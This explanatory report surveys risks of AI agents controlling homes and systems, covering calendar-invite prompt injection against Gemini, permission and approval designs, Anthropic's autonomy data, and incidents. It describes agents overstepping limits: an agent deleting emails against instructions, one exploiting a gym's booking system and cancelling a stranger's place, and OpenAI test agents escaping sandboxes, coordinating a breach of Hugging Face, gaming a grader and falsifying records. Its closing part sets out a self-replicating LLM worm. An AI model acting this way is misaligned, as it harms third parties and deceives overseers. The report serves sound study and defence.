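An agent can take a wrong action when it responds to the owner's request. Prompt injection lets someone else cause a wrong action by planting text that the agent mistakes for an instruction.

The weakness arises because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the owner's request and whatever it has looked up as text, and has to infer from context which parts to follow. Conventional software usually keeps commands and data apart, so a calendar program can display the words "delete everything" without deleting anything. Training makes the model better at telling which parts to follow, and developers can mark retrieved material as untrusted, but the model may still get it wrong.

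*Invitation Is All You Need!* (August 2025) demonstrated attacks on Google's assistants using instructions hidden in ordinary material such as calendar invitations and emails. An attacker only had to send the invitation. If the victim later asked Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini read the hidden text along with the real appointments and could act on it. In the household demonstrations, Gemini operated lights, a window and a boiler.

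The study covered 14 attack scenarios, only some of which targeted homes. In others, Gemini sent spam, leaked private information or started a video call that showed the victim to the attacker. The researchers sorted the attacks into five classes, by whether they affected a single conversation, left something in the assistant's long-term memory, misused a tool, triggered another Gemini agent or opened another app on the phone.

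The class of attack that matters most for a house is setting off another agent. The calendar function only needed to read appointments, but the same assistant could also operate Google Home, so text that entered through the calendar could affect the boiler. Neither function is alarming by itself. Strangers could send calendar invitations long before AI assistants existed, but those invitations had no effect on the heating.

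#### How severe the attacks were

The researchers rated each threat by how likely it was and how much harm it could do, and placed 73% of the threats they analysed in the high or critical range. This figure does not measure the share of users an attacker would succeed against. The ratings depend on the researchers' judgement of what an attacker would find practical.

The attacks may have been less reliable than the demonstrations suggest. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of such attacks, notes that the hidden text can take effect only when the user asks about calendar events, and even then doesn't always work. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to open a particular window at a particular time, but it matters much less to someone who sends the same invitation to 100,000 people and is content if it works on a few hundred.

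Google learned of the attacks before publication and deployed defences against them. The measures it described in mid-2025 included asking users to confirm certain sensitive actions and using classifiers to screen incoming material for malicious instructions. When the researchers reassessed the threats with defences in place, the ratings fell sharply, to between very low and medium. However, attackers adapt, and a classifier that catches the published attacks may miss one that is worded differently.

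The defences protect Gemini, but an outside agent that connects through Home MCP may also read web pages and the owner's email and calendar through services unrelated to Google. If hidden text in an email misleads that agent into opening the blinds, Google's server receives only the command and a valid key. Google can refuse certain commands, but it has little way of knowing why the agent sent this one.

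AI Central reports that the US National Security Agency published security guidance on MCP in June 2026, and that its main concerns included prompt injection and uncontrolled automated actions. The agency recommended vetting the software, separating systems by how much they can be trusted, and filtering outgoing connections. These precautions are reasonable for an organisation with a security team, but a household would have to manage them by itself.

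### Whether permission limits hold

Google's server enforces the ban on unlocking doors, so the ban does not depend on the agent's judgement. If a hidden instruction convinced the agent that the owner was locked out, and the agent sent the unlock command, the server would still refuse it. The server would also refuse the command if the agent had misheard the owner or decided on its own to open the door. This is a considerable advantage over telling the agent to be careful, because an attacker who can mislead the agent can also mislead it about what being careful requires.

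A ban of this kind has three weaknesses. The first is that it only covers the commands someone thought to list. Unlocking a door is an obvious one to include because it could let in a burglar. But an oven that comes on while the family is away, or a heater that stays off during a hard frost, could do more damage than many burglaries. An agent may need to control heating and kitchen appliances to be of much use. Whether a command is dangerous also depends on the circumstances. Turning off the bedroom heating is harmless in June but might not be in January if an elderly person is asleep in the room.

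Another weakness is that a permitted action can lead to a forbidden one. In an example from Marghalani and colleagues, a robot vacuum's daily run unlocks the front door through two rules. Since November, Google has let outside agents control robot vacuums. In a house with similar rules, perhaps set up years ago in the lock maker's app, an agent could unlock the door without sending the command that Google blocks. It might do so by accident when it starts the vacuum to clean the hall.

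The November change makes such chains easier to create, because agents can now write rules as well as trigger them. It also lets agents weaken the owner's existing protections. An agent still cannot delete an automation, which TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* (2026) lists as a remaining limit, but it can disable one. If an automation turns on the porch light and sends an alert when a sensor detects movement at night, disabling it stops both responses just as deleting it would. The owner can switch a disabled automation back on, but only once they know it is off.

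Finally, a ban on actions does little to protect information. An agent that can read the event log can work out when the house is usually empty and which evenings the children are alone. Hidden text could cause the agent to pass this on without operating any device. Limiting what the agent can read would help, as Google does by requiring separate consent for face recognition, but it would also remove much of the reason for connecting an agent.

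The software that enforces permissions can itself be faulty. DJI's servers were supposed to check which vacuums a customer could control, but for thousands of homes they didn't. MCP adds risk because the standard leaves authentication optional and does not define different levels of access for different users, as AI Central points out. Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* also mentions data breaches since companies began adopting MCP. Google addresses the missing authentication by requiring a sign-in for Home MCP, but this doesn't protect an owner whose agent also connects to someone else's badly secured server and reads instructions planted there.

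Platforms can also let the owner set the limits. Home Assistant is an open-source smart-home platform that people can run on a computer at home. Its documentation page *Model Context Protocol* describes a similar connection that lets an outside AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, use the tools the owner allows. This suits owners who know what they are doing, but it relies on them to judge which tools are safe.

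### Asking the owner every time

Requiring the owner's approval for every command would seem to prevent many actions the owner didn't ask for, because someone who asked only about tomorrow's appointments has good reason to refuse a request to open the window.

The usual objection to asking owners for approval is that people who receive constant requests stop reading them. Suppose an agent sends 40 commands a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. The owner would approve harmless requests for about 25 days, on average, before a harmful one appeared, and by then they would probably be approving requests without reading them. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about users who approve everything. Yu and colleagues combined IoTGPT's checks into a single review to save the user effort. This reduces interruptions, but it also lets a user approve the whole plan with one careless tap.

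This reply is largely right about the problem with asking for approval of every command, but it doesn't show that people would ignore a rare request. Someone who hasn't seen a confirmation for a month is more likely to stop and think when asked to confirm turning on the oven in an empty house. It is harder to choose which commands should need approval. A sensible rule would consider how much harm a command could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Under that rule, lamps would never need approval, and ovens usually would when nobody is home. If an agent writes automations, the owner would approve each rule once and the platform would run it many times, so that approval deserves more attention than most.

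The form of a question also affects whether people think before answering. "Which bedroom?" requires some thought because "yes" is not a possible reply. When the choice is "allow" or "deny", people may choose "allow" without thinking because it ends the interruption and lets the task continue. Gemini's clarifying questions were meant to prevent wrong guesses, not attacks, but a similar design could make approvals more meaningful, for example by asking the owner which window they wanted open and for how long. People would tolerate only a limited number of these questions, and in April Google was already adjusting Gemini to ask fewer unnecessary ones.

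Approval also has to come from someone who can judge the request. If an agent asks permission to change a rule that the owner's partner wrote two years ago, the owner may not know what depends on it. A ban on agents changing rules would at least not depend on the owner knowing this.

### Who can stop an agent in the house

A company that connects an agent to Google Home has the owner's permission, unlike the operators of a botnet. The owner usually chooses the goal and the agent chooses the actions, though after a successful prompt injection an attacker chooses both. The agent can take a much wider range of actions than a driverless taxi, and Google widened that range within two months of launch. One agent's mistake normally affects only one household, but the same hidden text could reach many households at once. When Google changes the model behind Gemini for Home, any improvements or flaws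 in the new model's decisions affect every home that uses it.

An owner who notices a problem can disconnect the agent from Google Home, and can generally turn off lamps and heaters at the switch or plug. One household's agent is therefore far easier to stop than Kimwolf or a street full of stalled taxis. But disconnecting the agent only prevents new commands. Any rule it has already created is saved in Google Home and would presumably keep running, so the owner also has to open the app and work out which rules the agent wrote.

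## How much autonomy AI agents have in everyday use

Few households have connected an AI agent to their devices yet. Most agents work on computers for programmers and companies, and the firms that supply the agents can record what they do. Those records are the best evidence of how much autonomy people give agents in practice, but they contain very little about physical devices.

The main study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic can follow these sessions from start to finish, so it can measure how long the agent works and when the user steps in. The rest came from the API that other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. These agents do many kinds of work for thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably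 link one request to the next, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls (actions such as editing a file or sending a message).

For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations. Claude classified the calls and rated each from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Anthropic treats these ratings as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

### How long an agent works alone

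A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The duration that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users brought different work. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job in less time.

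By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they do so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

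That is plausible, but the common reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. Claude inferred these reasons from the sessions. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The study did not measure how many harmful actions people caught by either method.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it does this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. About a third of these stops are to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% are to seek approval or confirmation before an action. These questions are useful, but the model has to recognise that it should ask.

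Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and found that users typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it.

### Human involvement and actions that cannot be undone

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The first figure is probably too high, because Anthropic found that Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

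People were also less involved in more complex tasks. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step is impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

About 8,000 of the actions in the sample (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 40 actions a day would take an irreversible one roughly every three days. Many of these may be minor, since Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

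Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls and probably lowers the overall rate of irreversible ones, because programmers can test code before release and can usually restore an earlier version. If none of the software calls were irreversible, the rate for the other calls would be about 1.6%. Physical actions may be harder to undo. If an agent switches off a freezer and the food thaws, switching it back on won't undo the thawing.

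### How little of this involves physical devices

Anthropic gives no figure for physical devices. The uses it lists after software are business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, each with no more than a few per cent of calls. Two groups of riskier actions come closest to involving devices. One is moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, which Claude rated 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. The other is responding to fires and giving fire safety information. Anthropic cannot tell whether such actions were real or simulated, and its method leaves out any activity that only a few customers carry out.

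Evidence from outside the company supports this. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools that developers had built for agents by February 2026. Software and IT tools made up 67% of the total. Tools for industry, logistics, healthcare, public safety and several other fields together made up 5% of the total and under 1% of downloads.

These figures could miss much household use. The categories come from a US list of occupations, and running one's own home is not an occupation, so a tool that dims lamps could have been counted under IT. Download counts also leave out many connections that run on a company's own servers. Both studies ended months before Google opened its smart-home platform to outside agents.

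Stein also found that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. This matters for the future of connected devices because an agent with a browser doesn't need a special tool for a thermostat if the owner can control it from a web page.

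### Why one company's users may not be typical

Anthropic acknowledges that agents built on other models may behave differently, and that its strongest findings come from a single product used overwhelmingly for software development. Programmers are unusually able to supervise an agent because they understand the work and find out quickly when code does not run. Someone who asks an agent to manage a heating system may not discover a mistake until the energy bill arrives.

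The sample also counts calls rather than agents or people, so a coding agent that edits the same file 200 times appears 200 times, while one that books a single flight may appear only a few times. Many of the riskiest calls seem to have been security tests, which makes everyday use look more dangerous than it is. Customers may have human checks that Anthropic cannot see, but they may also run agents with far fewer safeguards on another company's model.

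Anthropic sells the agent, so it also has a commercial interest in how people interpret the results. It uses the results to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action, because it says such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. There are good reasons to doubt that constant approval works, but the study does not show that watching the agent and interrupting it works better.

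### The inbox and the gym

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting on her email, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her pleading with the agent by instant message and ordering it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, and wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini.

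Dataconomy reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. Both accounts rely on Yue's own posts.

According to Dataconomy, the large inbox triggered a technical process that removed Yue's instruction to wait. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agents often condense the earlier part of a long session, and the summary can omit an instruction. If this is what happened, the agent lost Yue's instruction rather than overriding it. A mail service that required her approval for every deletion would have protected the messages either way.

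The other case began with a sold-out fitness class in Melbourne. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that a man's AI assistant found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the system let customers cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger from the list. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) identifies the assistant as an OpenClaw agent, like Yue's.

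The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that when the man asked the agent to undo this, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back". The harm was small. The other customer lost a place on a waiting list, not a confirmed booking, according to the Australian government's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency (ASD, 2026).

The gym's system, like DJI's servers, failed to check what each customer was allowed to access. But the owner of the DJI vacuum had set out to investigate how it communicated, while nobody had asked the gym agent to look for weaknesses. The user gave the agent a goal, and it reached that goal by a method he had not suggested. If the story is accurate, this is general agency on a small scale. The story comes from one man, and ACS notes that he works for a company that sells AI products.

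Anadolu, a Turkish news agency, asked two academics about such incidents. John Thickstun of Cornell University thinks the agents pursue the objective they were given in a way nobody intended, and he warns against treating every case as "rogue AI". Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, calls the gym case "a perfect example" of an AI doing what someone wants in an unwanted way. He thinks there have now been so many incidents, including several in security tests, that they are hard to dismiss as publicity. Neither academic estimates how often such incidents happen.

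### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

News reports are not enough to calculate a failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of tasks attempted, because they cover an unknown fraction of failures and omit the number of tasks. Two serious failures in a year would be alarming if 1,000 people used agents but reassuring if 100 million did.

The failures that reach the news are also unusual. Yue's post had close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and her job surely helped. An accountant who lost 200 emails would probably have attracted no attention. Many other failures go unreported because nobody notices them; the gym customer who dropped off the waiting list, for example, may never have learned why.

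Incident databases have the same problems. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) records one event, but there is no matching record of the class bookings that agents made without trouble. The number of entries could double because agents became worse, because twice as many people were using them, or because journalists became more interested. A single well-documented case can still prove that a kind of failure is possible.

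Anthropic's averages have the opposite weakness, because they can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million tool calls has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion calls. Even if the sample included the failure, the classifier could miss it. A call that cancels a gym reservation looks routine unless the surrounding text shows that the reservation belongs to someone else.

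### What developers disclose about stopping

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It rated their autonomy on the five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, where the user is an operator at level 1 and only an observer at level 5.

| Type of agent | Usual level | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 1–3 | Gives the next instruction after each turn |
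| Browser agent | 4–5 | Has little chance to steer until the task ends |
| Business agent, while someone designs it | 1–2 | Sets the triggers, actions and limits |
| Business agent, once deployed | 3–5 | Often none, because an event such as a new email starts it |

Developers of 20 of the 30 agents document a way to pause or stop them. Four agents, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, run autonomously with no documented way to pause or stop them. Some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once, which makes customers reluctant to use the control if the other agents are doing useful work.

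The researchers relied on public information and did not test the agents, so some agents may have undocumented stop buttons, and documented ones may not work when someone needs them. Developers disclosed even less about safety in general. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in, and 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to submit corrections, and four companies made substantive comments.

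People other than the user may also need to stop an agent, but six of the 30 agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes them hard to identify and block. Nearly all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a flaw in one model could affect many products.

### Granted and possible autonomy

Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". It compares its usage data with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Anthropic's data, almost no Claude Code turn lasted an hour. However, METR's estimate measures how long a person would need, while Anthropic's data measures how long the model worked, which may be much shorter for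 the same task.

Anthropic also found that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users' growing trust and product improvements played a part. Among the company's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A more capable model could explain that result just as well.

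The gap is probably real, though nobody has measured its size. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. A company can raise that limit to 1,000 in an afternoon without waiting for a better model, so the low autonomy recorded today is weak evidence about how much autonomy agents will have next year.

People can also grant more autonomy than they mean to. Yue wanted the agent to ask before acting, but its permissions let it delete messages without asking.

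## The OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They gained administrator-level access to part of the company's servers, a more serious breach than that of the agent that hacked a gym's booking system and took one stranger off a waiting list. The attack is the clearest case so far of AI agents acting on other people's networked systems without permission.

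OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them, but it chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. They had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. They could not rule out that it misled them.

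### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a target program. Under the instructions, it could use only one specified flaw and would fail if it used any other method.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. To keep this safe, it ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other.

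From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that was also available to the public.

Many of the tasks seem to have had no solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. A person might have reported such a task as broken, but the agents kept looking for another way to pass.

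### From a message board to Hugging Face

The two reports give this sequence, in universal time:

1. On 8 July, agents got past the barriers and reached the internet. That night, one of them began leaving messages for others in a shared service that supplied software packages. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100.
2. On 9 July, an agent with a large budget began to coordinate the work, and eventually sent hundreds of assignments.
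3. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board.
4. On 11 July, agents extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and by about 4 p.m. they were running their own commands there. Hundreds dropped other work to join in.
5. By early on 12 July, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.
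6. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still active.

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the only customer assets they accessed were test solutions stored in five datasets. The agents also used a stranger's account on another company's storage service and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider.

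The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how to fool a grader, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how each agent had obtained its flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

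In the reasoning recorded in the transcripts, the models often acknowledged before acting that the attack was out of bounds. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. A third had credentials that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to do either but continued investigating.

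Such restraint was rare. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents launched, but most of the others never found the board.

### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI's agents had been misusing the package service for months before the attack.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
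|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other in the service during training | Reports no response at the time |
| 26 May | Used the service to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this, but the misuse continued |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network, which set off an alert | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service, which they had taken over as administrators | Rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |

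Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the messages between agents were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

The June alert was hard to interpret because staff expect hacking in a hacking test, so an agent that scans a network looks as if it is doing its job. The decision to resume tests in July is much harder to understand, because it came two days after the investigation found that agents had taken over a service outside their sandboxes.

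### How the attack ended

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. Hugging Face removed the remaining agents the next day.

After Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion, OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI realized only on 20 July that its test agents were responsible, after an alert about agents that had by then taken control of part of its cloud systems. Some of those agents, which ran on a different internal model, had found material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

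OpenAI then halted ExploitGym, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything running on the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too. OpenAI therefore took nine days to finish switching off its own models on its own computers, though nothing in either report suggests that the models resisted.

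OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read the agents' reasoning. It says the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that the models' tendency to break into outside systems during the test fell by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions and software used in its coding product. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, and the second is preliminary.

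### More than 100 notices

OpenAI then searched about 50 petabytes of records for similar behaviour. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that it had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. OpenAI also sent notices when it could not tell whether the information involved was meant to be public, so a notice does not mean that agents hacked the recipient. In one confirmed case, an agent researching public spending on medicine bypassed the restrictions of a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system in June. The authorities did not hear about it until September. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the Hugging Face attack remained the most severe case OpenAI had found.

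California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had disclosed only 27 of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). OpenAI has not admitted this, despite the article's headline. It denies systematically neglecting safety and says every major developer faces the same risks.

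Some evidence supports the second point. In incidents at Anthropic and Meta the same summer, a misconfigured test had left the internet reachable. These incidents are weaker evidence of agents' ability to break through barriers, because the agents already had internet access, but they show that a test can fail to contain agents that have no unusual skill. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

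### Whether this was loss of control

John Thickstun's warning against treating every such incident as "rogue AI" fits much of this case, which can be read as an extreme version of a familiar engineering problem. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. OpenAI also found that training had encouraged this behaviour, because agents were sometimes rewarded for cheating or probing their surroundings. Both became more common as training went on.

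Bruce Schneier took a similar view of the gym case. He differs from Thickstun mainly in thinking that such incidents are now too numerous to dismiss. One of METR's investigators goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot".

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others, which does not fit the idea that they were only pursuing their assigned goal. One was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but another agent pressed it to honour its commitment because the result would "save hundreds", and it appears to have agreed. OpenAI had given each agent one task to complete alone, and nobody had assigned them the goal of helping the group. A likely explanation is that the model had learned in training to collaborate and carried the habit over to a setting where collaboration was forbidden.

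In the same episode, an agent volunteered for an experiment likely to end its run, which counts against the more alarming reading that it was trying to preserve itself.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts also showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. Their reasoning was always about deceiving the automated grader, never people. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a falsified record would still mislead a person who later relied on it.

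OpenAI could have lost control of the agents even if they were pursuing the goal it assigned, because an instruction includes limits as well as an aim. A salesman who burgles a competitor to meet his sales target is still pursuing the target, but he is not under his manager's control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) itself calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

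The attack was a loss of control in the local sense, because the people responsible did not stop the agents in time to prevent harm. OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time between 8 and 13 July, but it didn't know it needed to. The attack falls far short of loss of control in the strong sense used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the two companies regained control within weeks. It would probably count as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, since nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion.

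### What carries over to physical devices

The agents broke into servers without moving any actuator. But many connected devices are controlled by servers, and the same skills would work on those. The agents started with credentials that users had left in public, and in under 13 hours they went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face has its own security staff, but the maker of a cheap lock or heater may have much weaker defences. DJI's faulty permission check exposed thousands of vacuums to a hobbyist. An agent with similar access to a device maker's servers might be able to command every unit the maker had sold.

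This makes it easier to believe that AI systems can get access to many devices and use them for their own ends. It is weaker evidence that they would be inclined to do so. The agents went to Hugging Face because they thought it held information about their test, and a device such as a thermostat would not have helped them. The agent that declined to restart or delete servers may also have been more cautious about causing damage than about stealing, but the evidence for this is a single transcript.

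A more realistic danger is an agent whose task already involves devices. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut a building's heating bill and judges it by the meter readings. If it can't save energy, an agent with these habits might look for a way to alter the readings. No one has reported such a case, but it would be the same kind of cheating, and other equipment may depend on the falsified readings.

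Recovery would also be harder with connected devices. Hugging Face's security team took two weeks to cancel the stolen credentials and repair its servers, according to the California suit, but those steps would not fix physical damage such as a burst pipe. OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done, and a house without heating in a hard frost can be badly damaged in a night.

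## Worms that use language models to spread between machines

OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because their models ran on its own computers. Shutting them down would have been much harder if they had copied themselves onto other people's machines. In 2026, two research groups showed in a laboratory that language models can copy themselves this way when told to. Their agents broke into a machine and installed a working copy of themselves, which then attacked the next machine.

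### Why one patch no longer stops a worm

A conventional worm carries attacks that its author wrote in advance. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. But it relied on a flaw whose patch had been available for months, and patched computers were safe from that attack.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model instead of a fixed set of attacks. The model examines each machine for a weakness and writes an attack to exploit it. If the attack fails, the model can use the result to choose another.

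Suppose an office has a server with an unpatched flaw, a printer that accepts new software from anyone, and a camera that still has its factory password. A conventional worm that exploits only the server's flaw cannot infect the printer or the camera, so patching the server ends the outbreak. A worm guided by a language model might be able to exploit all three weaknesses, so it could still spread after the owner patched the server.

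Some weaknesses can't be patched, such as a password reused across several services, says Nicolas Papernot, who led the research, in an AFP interview published in The Standard as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*. He also expects AI to make it worthwhile to attack neglected machines that human attackers never had time for, such as a laptop in a basement. Patching still helps, but each patch closes only one route and the owner has to close all of them.

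### The Toronto experiment

Papernot's team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built such a worm and released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, or simulated computers. These machines stood in for Linux and Windows servers, workstations and connected devices, including a camera, a printer, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. Each had at least one known flaw, which the researchers had put there. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and did not help the worm once it had started.

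The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers did not name or retrain. The model fits in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. Anyone can download it, so no company could cut off the worm's access.

In an average run, the worm identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. The paper reports that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure comes from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws identified. The paper's figure for copying, 61.8% of the network, is correct.

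The worm often failed and tried again. Across all 15 runs, its attempts went as follows:

| Stage reached | Attempts | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a machine | 954 | 100% |
| Identified the right flaw | 785 | 82% |
| Gained administrator-level control | 346 | 36% |
| Launched a working copy | 306 | 32% |

Guan and colleagues report that the model took over machines in 44% of the attempts in which it had identified the flaw. Its most common mistake in those attempts was writing attack code that did not work. Newer models write much better code, so this limit has probably eased.

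Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up published information about these flaws, and it gained control in 41 of 67 attempts. The researchers did not test whether it could discover unknown flaws. It may be able to spread without doing so, because many owners install patches months late.

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network. It spread much more slowly than Mirai, which used fixed code, because it queried its language model hundreds of times for each target. Faster chips and more efficient models would speed it up.

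The agent also rewrote its own code several times after an attack or a copy had failed, although nobody had told it to. The researchers had expected that a program with full control of a machine could disable any safeguard on it. They therefore used controls outside the virtual machines to isolate the network, and the worm, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not escape.

### How small devices borrow their reasoning

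A security camera has far less than the 80 gigabytes of GPU memory needed to run the worm's model, so the worm installs only the agent program on the camera. The program sends prompts to a machine that can run the model, then carries out the model's instructions from the camera.

The camera is still useful to the worm. It may be able to reach machines that the GPU server cannot, and it may store passwords that work on other machines. If an attack from another machine fails, the worm can also try again from the camera.

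The worm is designed to install a new copy of the model whenever it takes over a machine with a suitable GPU. Agents on smaller machines can then use that copy, and if one GPU machine goes offline, they can switch to another. Guan and colleagues therefore argue that the worm has no single point whose removal would stop it.

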